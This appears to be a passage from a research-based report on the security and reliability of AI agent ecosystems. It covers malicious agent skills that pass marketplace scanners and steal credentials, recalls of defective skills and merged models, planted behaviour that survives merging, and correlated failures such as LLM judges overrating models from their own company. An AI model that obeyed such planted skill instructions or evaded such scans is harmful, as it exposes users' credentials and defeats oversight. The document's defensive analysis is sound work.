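Marketplaces increasingly scan skills automatically, but the scanners have performed poorly in tests. The security company AIR built a harmless imitation of a malicious skill and promoted it through a marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe and that, by AIR's account, the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes test skills that passed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to devise and build.

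Malicious skills also get past scanners in practice. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that already had security checks. Its detector flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious.

Stricter scanning would catch more malicious skills but could also produce more false alarms. According to *Context Matters* (2026), automatic scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. It would flag 2,070 skills, about 4% of them malicious. Users who see that many warnings may start to ignore them.

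Scanning can reduce the number of obvious attacks, but a skill that passes may still be unsafe. Engineers could also run a new skill in an isolated environment and watch what it does, which is how Zenity Labs observed the Paperclip skills collecting credentials.

### Permissions, origin and pinned versions

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm that a malicious skill can do if it passes every check. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that such a skill can take complete control of an agent's identity because nothing stops it from using the agent's own authority. An agent that fills in expense forms doesn't need access to its owner's cloud passwords, so engineers can withhold it. Withholding access reduces the damage from each copy of the skill but not necessarily the number of copies. Restricting which agents can publish skills or pass them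 to others would also slow the spread. The case for limiting permissions rests more on reasoning than on measurements of how well it works.

Knowing a skill's origin helps users avoid imitations. The Paperclip campaign depended on people confusing one account name with another, which a verified link to the real developer could have prevented. Popularity is a poor substitute. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in AIR's test, neither GitHub stars nor the skill's reputation as open-source software revealed the problem. A verified origin shows who published a component, but it doesn't rule out honest errors or unwanted traits that the developer hasn't noticed.

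Pinning a version means using one exact copy until someone approves a change. Users who installed a Paperclip skill between 5 and 10 July and pinned it would have kept a harmless version. But pinning also preserves defects, so those who pinned the skill after 11 July would have kept the malicious instructions. In AIR's test, the skill referred agents to an outside web page that AIR could change after the scan, and pinning the skill file wouldn't have prevented changes to that page.

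If a server always supplies the current version of a skill, a correction reaches every agent quickly, but so does a malicious change. One compromise is to test each update on a few agents before the rest adopt it.

### What a recall can reach

A recall tries to remove a defective component after agents have adopted it. If it reaches a share v of the copies before they are passed on, each copy leads to only

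R = n(1 − c)(1 − v)

further copies. In the example with R = 1.2, a recall that reaches half of them in time lowers R to 0.6, and the defect dies out.

Marketplaces can act quickly once someone reports a skill. ClawHub added a feature that automatically hides a skill after more than three users report it, though four hostile accounts could presumably hide a harmless skill this way. *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified 157 malicious skills, and all of them were gone after the researchers reported them.

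Removing a listing stops new downloads but doesn't delete the copies people already have. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to remove the skills from the Paperclip campaign themselves. Zenity Labs adds that copied instructions may remain in other repositories. Anyone whose agent ran the malicious software also needed to change the exposed passwords, since deleting the skill doesn't recover stolen information.

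A recall by name can miss copies of a skill published under other names. Security vendor Snyk's report *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that ClawHub removed on 3 February 2026. A variant with a slightly different name remained and already had nearly 100 installs. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also reports that attackers republished the same skill under new names and accounts.

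Ordinary copying causes a similar difficulty. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 listings from two marketplaces but kept only 31,132 unique skills after filtering, mainly because the same skills appeared in both. Anyone recalling a skill therefore needs to search every marketplace for its contents, and may still miss a reworded copy.

### Recalling a component after merging

The most reliable way to remove a defective component after a merge is to redo the merge without it, which requires keeping the original components and a record of the merge.

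If the merge was a weighted sum and the model hasn't changed since, engineers can also undo it by subtracting what they added. For example, if they added 0.5τ to the model's weights, subtracting 0.5τ restores the earlier weights, apart from rounding errors. They need to have kept both τ and its coefficient.

Subtraction is less reliable if engineers have to estimate τ, for example by training a model to show the unwanted behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that strong subtraction of this kind often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while weaker subtraction may leave some of the problem. Subtraction is also less reliable after further training, because the other weights may have adapted to the defective change.

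MOSAIC agents don't keep borrowed masks separate. So if an engineer discovers a defective mask a month after an exchange, the practical choice would be to restore a copy of the agent saved before the exchange and repeat the later training.

Repeated merging spreads a defect to more models, but in smaller amounts. If a model averages its weights equally with those of a defective model, it takes on half the harmful change. A third model averaged with the second takes on a quarter, and a fourth averaged with the third takes on an eighth. Some of these changes may be too small to have any effect, but planted behaviour can survive the averaging of two or three models, so engineers would have to test each model to find out.

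Through subliminal learning, a student model may acquire a trait from a defective teacher just by training on the teacher's output, without ever receiving its weights. Deleting that output afterwards doesn't change the student. To find every affected model, engineers would need to know which models had trained on the teacher's output, as well as which had copied or merged its weights.

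## Do systems built from the same parts fail together?

Systems that share parts tend to fail together, but systems that don't often do too. In one experiment, five programs written by language models voted on each answer. Voting achieved 24% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed when one model wrote all five programs, and 44% when at least two models wrote them. Much of the overlap in different models' failures probably comes from similar training data, similar ability and inputs that are hard for every system. The main studies don't fully separate these causes from the effect of a shared component.

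### How a common cause changes the odds

Suppose that three systems each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a common backbone. The shared cause occurs 2% of the time and makes all three systems fail. The rest of the time, each system fails independently with probability 8.2%, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is

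0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times as high as before, although testing any single system would give the same result in both cases. Adding more systems barely helps, as with the robot arms that all ran one policy.

A shared cause does less damage when the systems vote. A majority vote of three systems is wrong when at least two fail, which happens 2.8% of the time if they fail independently and 3.9% of the time with the shared cause.

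Systems that share no parts can also fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each of three unrelated systems fails on 55% of hard inputs and 5% of the others. Each system still fails 10% of the time, but all three fail together 1.7% of the time, almost as often as with the shared cause.

For two systems, let a(x) and b(x) be their chances of failing on input x. If nothing but the input links their failures, the chance that both fail is

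E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E is the average over all inputs, and the covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both systems. In the example above, the covariance raises the chance that both systems fail from 1% to 3.25%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to a model that writes software and another that checks it.

A count of joint failures therefore can't show that a shared component caused them. A good test would compare systems with and without the component while keeping ability, training data and input difficulty the same.

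### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that monoculture can lower overall welfare even if the algorithm is better than the methods it replaces.

Suppose, for example, that two firms each hire one person from the same 20 candidates, one of whom is far better than the rest. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. If the outstanding candidate is still available, a firm using its own judgement picks that person 60% of the time, and the two firms make independent mistakes. Both firms could instead use the same algorithm, which ranks the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and otherwise puts that person at a random place further down.

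The table shows firm A's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Firm B uses its own judgement | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its own judgement | 42% | 36% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | 56% | 40.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate falls from 42% to 40.5%, and the chance that either of them does falls from 84% to 81%. This happens because a second firm that judges separately often hires the outstanding candidate when the first has missed them, while one that shares the algorithm takes the next name on the same faulty list.

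The harm depends on the numbers. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time, both firms would be better off using it.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern from whole algorithms to their parts. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same components are more likely to produce the same outcomes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) reports that they measured how far separate systems reject the same people and found support for the hypothesis. Components here include training data, so evidence for the hypothesis isn't always evidence about shared weights or modules.

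### Language models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

The last three rows of the table come from a statistical model that estimates how much each factor adds to agreement while holding the others constant. The final row is the sum of that model's published effects for two AI models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

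| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added when both models are more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. But these factors explain only a small part of the agreement. On HuggingFace, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures would still give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time.

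These labels are also poor guides to what models share. Two models can have the same architecture but separately trained weights, and models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

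Models may also agree because of the questions themselves. If one wrong option looks much more plausible than the others, unrelated models will tend to choose it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On one question, every model gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. Some of the "shared errors" in such studies may therefore be correct answers that the test marks as wrong.

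### Letting several programs vote

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much joint failures reduce the value of a backup. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then had groups of three or five programs vote on the output for each remaining test.

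A group counted as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, and groups of five reached 0.91. This gain was 44% of what the groups would have gained if their programs had failed independently, given how many tests each one failed.

| Groups of five programs | Reliability | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.94 | 24% |
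| From at least two models | 0.91 | 44% |
| All in one programming language | 0.92 | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 0.91 | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.90 | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.91 | 44% |

Using different models helped more than using different languages or prompts. Groups from a single model were more reliable only because strong models passed the basic tests more often and so made up more of those groups.

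Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing shared components, if the whole model counts as the component. It uses the same problems throughout, and the share of the possible gain adjusts for how good the programs are. But programs from one model depend on the same training data as well as the same weights, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

No combination of models voting together did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 for reliability. The strongest pair scored 0.97.

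Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting the tests that two programs both fail can therefore underestimate how similar their faults are.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about voting. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. Those programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test.

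On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. If three programs with the average single-program failure rate had failed independently, their majority would have been wrong less than once in a million inputs.

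The two studies are compatible. Ron and colleagues show that a vote can be much better than a typical program, while Nogueira and colleagues show that it may not beat the best one. Voting is most useful when engineers can't tell which program is best.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every program shared that specification, so switching to another model would not have removed this cause.

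### Choosing models that write differently

Engineers who want a varied group of models often can't see how the models were built. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to infer variety from ordinary responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the responses of 38 models by compressing them with software like that used to make zip files. Two texts that contain the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately.

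Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined together. The distance between the texts is

(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)]

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 180 bytes together, the distance between them is (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67. If they have much more in common and compress to 130 bytes together, the distance is 0.25. The researchers also scrambled each text and used the scrambled versions to remove the part of the distance that came from how often each character appeared, leaving the part that depended on the order of the characters.

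Models that were further apart on this adjusted measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks. After controls for the models' ability, how similar their responses were in meaning, and how often other models chose each wrong answer, the rank correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216, on a scale from −1 to 1. By contrast, models whose responses differed more in meaning did not fail together less often.

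This study controls for tempting wrong answers better than Kim and colleagues' study does, but it provides less evidence about shared parts. Two models may write alike because they have a common ancestor, similar training data or similar fine-tuning. The relationship is also modest, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of models chosen this way performs better.

### Traders that react in the same way

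Ross and colleagues studied how language models behave together in simulated financial markets. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, and the correlation was stronger for pairs that scored higher on general ability tests.

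As with the changes in merged models, averaging over more traders can't remove the correlated part of the remainders. With these seven models, averaging could reduce the variance from 0.021 for a single trader to no less than 0.010.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of two models having the same provider. But their seven models form only 21 pairs, and at most four of them could have shared a provider. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found.

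The researchers then ran markets in which language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. In another version, every model repeatedly received commentary claiming that its estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded in this version, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

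Similar behaviour can therefore help when the agents have good information and hurt when they don't. But the experiment varied the information and not the components, since all the language-model traders in each market used the same model. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, researchers would need to give the same false commentary to a market where the traders use several different models.

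### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a common worry about monoculture, that it will shut some people out of every opportunity, is weaker than it looks. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that monoculture can lower welfare.

If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. If the firms share an algorithm, a candidate the first firm rejects may be next on the list and get the second firm's job. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can get no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

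If rankings are random, each individual's risk of missing out is also the same with a shared algorithm as with separate ones. With two jobs and three candidates, a shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate misses out in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate misses out in 12, so the risk is one third in both cases.

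Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude a whole group if the shared algorithm is extremely biased against it. They also accept that several algorithms make better use of information than one algorithm of the same quality. But a single system could combine those algorithms into an ensemble, which would do at least as well and often better. They leave open whether firms could build such an ensemble in practice.

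Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations support parts of both positions. In one, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. Those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because the highest-rated applicants had more offers to choose from.

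Firms were worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used recent models from different companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Better accuracy can therefore outweigh some loss of variety.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to many tasks for AI agents. It relies on another applicant getting the job when one loses it, but if every robot fails to open a door, their failure doesn't lead to a success elsewhere.

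The ensemble argument applies, but the result depends on how the ensemble works. Suppose three policies for opening doors each fail 10% of the time, independently. If three robot arms each run a different policy, each arm fails 10% of the time, and all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If every arm instead runs all three policies and follows the majority, each arm fails only 2.8% of the time, but all the arms fail together. If an arm can tell that the door hasn't opened and try the next policy, it fails only 0.1% of the time.

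An ensemble adds another shared part, the code that combines the policies. A fault in that code could disable every arm, and copying the code would spread the fault like any other defect.

### Do AI errors pass to people?

People can act as a backup for AI systems, but a weaker one if they adopt the systems' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions.

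Spiro first had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Even unrelated forecasts can produce a high correlation here, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the answers are yes, and two forecasters guess around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, independently of each other and of the answers, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

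Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but they also moved towards the correct answers. After controlling for the correct answers, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

The result doesn't rule out an effect on people. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The second forecast for each question was the first made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Less experienced people may rely on AI more.

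Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were too confident or too cautious. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, though the comparison covers only five topics. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. If so, a person and a model could make the same mistake even if the person never consulted the model.

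### What reduces joint failure

Cohen and colleagues asked how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same input. The answer depends on why a model fails, which may be because its training data happens to lack the relevant examples or because of unlucky random choices during training.

If models fail together because they share training data, they need different data. When each of t models trains on its own independent sample and fails on an input with probability q, all of them fail with probability qᵗ. For q = 20%, three models fail together 0.8% of the time, but giving each one a full-sized sample takes three times as much data as training them all on the same sample.

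If the random choices made in training cause a model's errors, engineers can train again on the same data with new random choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for "replicable" learning methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples as long as the random choices stay the same. These methods' errors depend mainly on the random choices, so each new set of choices gives another chance of producing an accurate model.

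Retraining cannot supply missing examples. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may then fail on members of that group. With 500 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Agents that share a backbone could likewise all inherit a gap in its training data, until some of them get experience that fills it. The proofs cover models that sort inputs into two classes, so they are only a guide to how more complex agents behave.

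Buying systems from different vendors is a simpler way to seek variety, but the systems still have some things in common. The table, adapted from Ghanem, lists what two AI systems may share.

| What the systems may share | How it can make them fail together | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same bad habits or tampered examples | Usually not |
| Base weights or a common teacher model | Both make nearly identical errors | Partly |
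| The vendor's training and evaluation methods | Both have the same habits when judging work | Yes |
| Tools, prompts and retrieved documents | One malicious instruction reaches both | No |
| Method of checking | A learned checker misses what a learned writer gets wrong | No |
| Specification | Both follow the same mistaken requirement | No |

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

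A different kind of check may therefore help more than a different vendor. Fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of unusual inputs, and mathematical proofs don't depend on the text used to train language models, so they can catch errors that several models would miss. But they catch only the kinds of errors they cover, and they can't establish whether the specification describes the right behavior, which is one reason Ghanem would keep people responsible for the specification.

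Shared mistakes make it riskier to use language models to check one another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others' answers and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

Engineers can measure this problem for a particular pair of systems. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. If a checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the pair would let through three times as many flaws as engineers would expect from the test with planted flaws. The comparison is fair only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the writer's, since a checker could miss the writer's flaws because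 they are more subtle.
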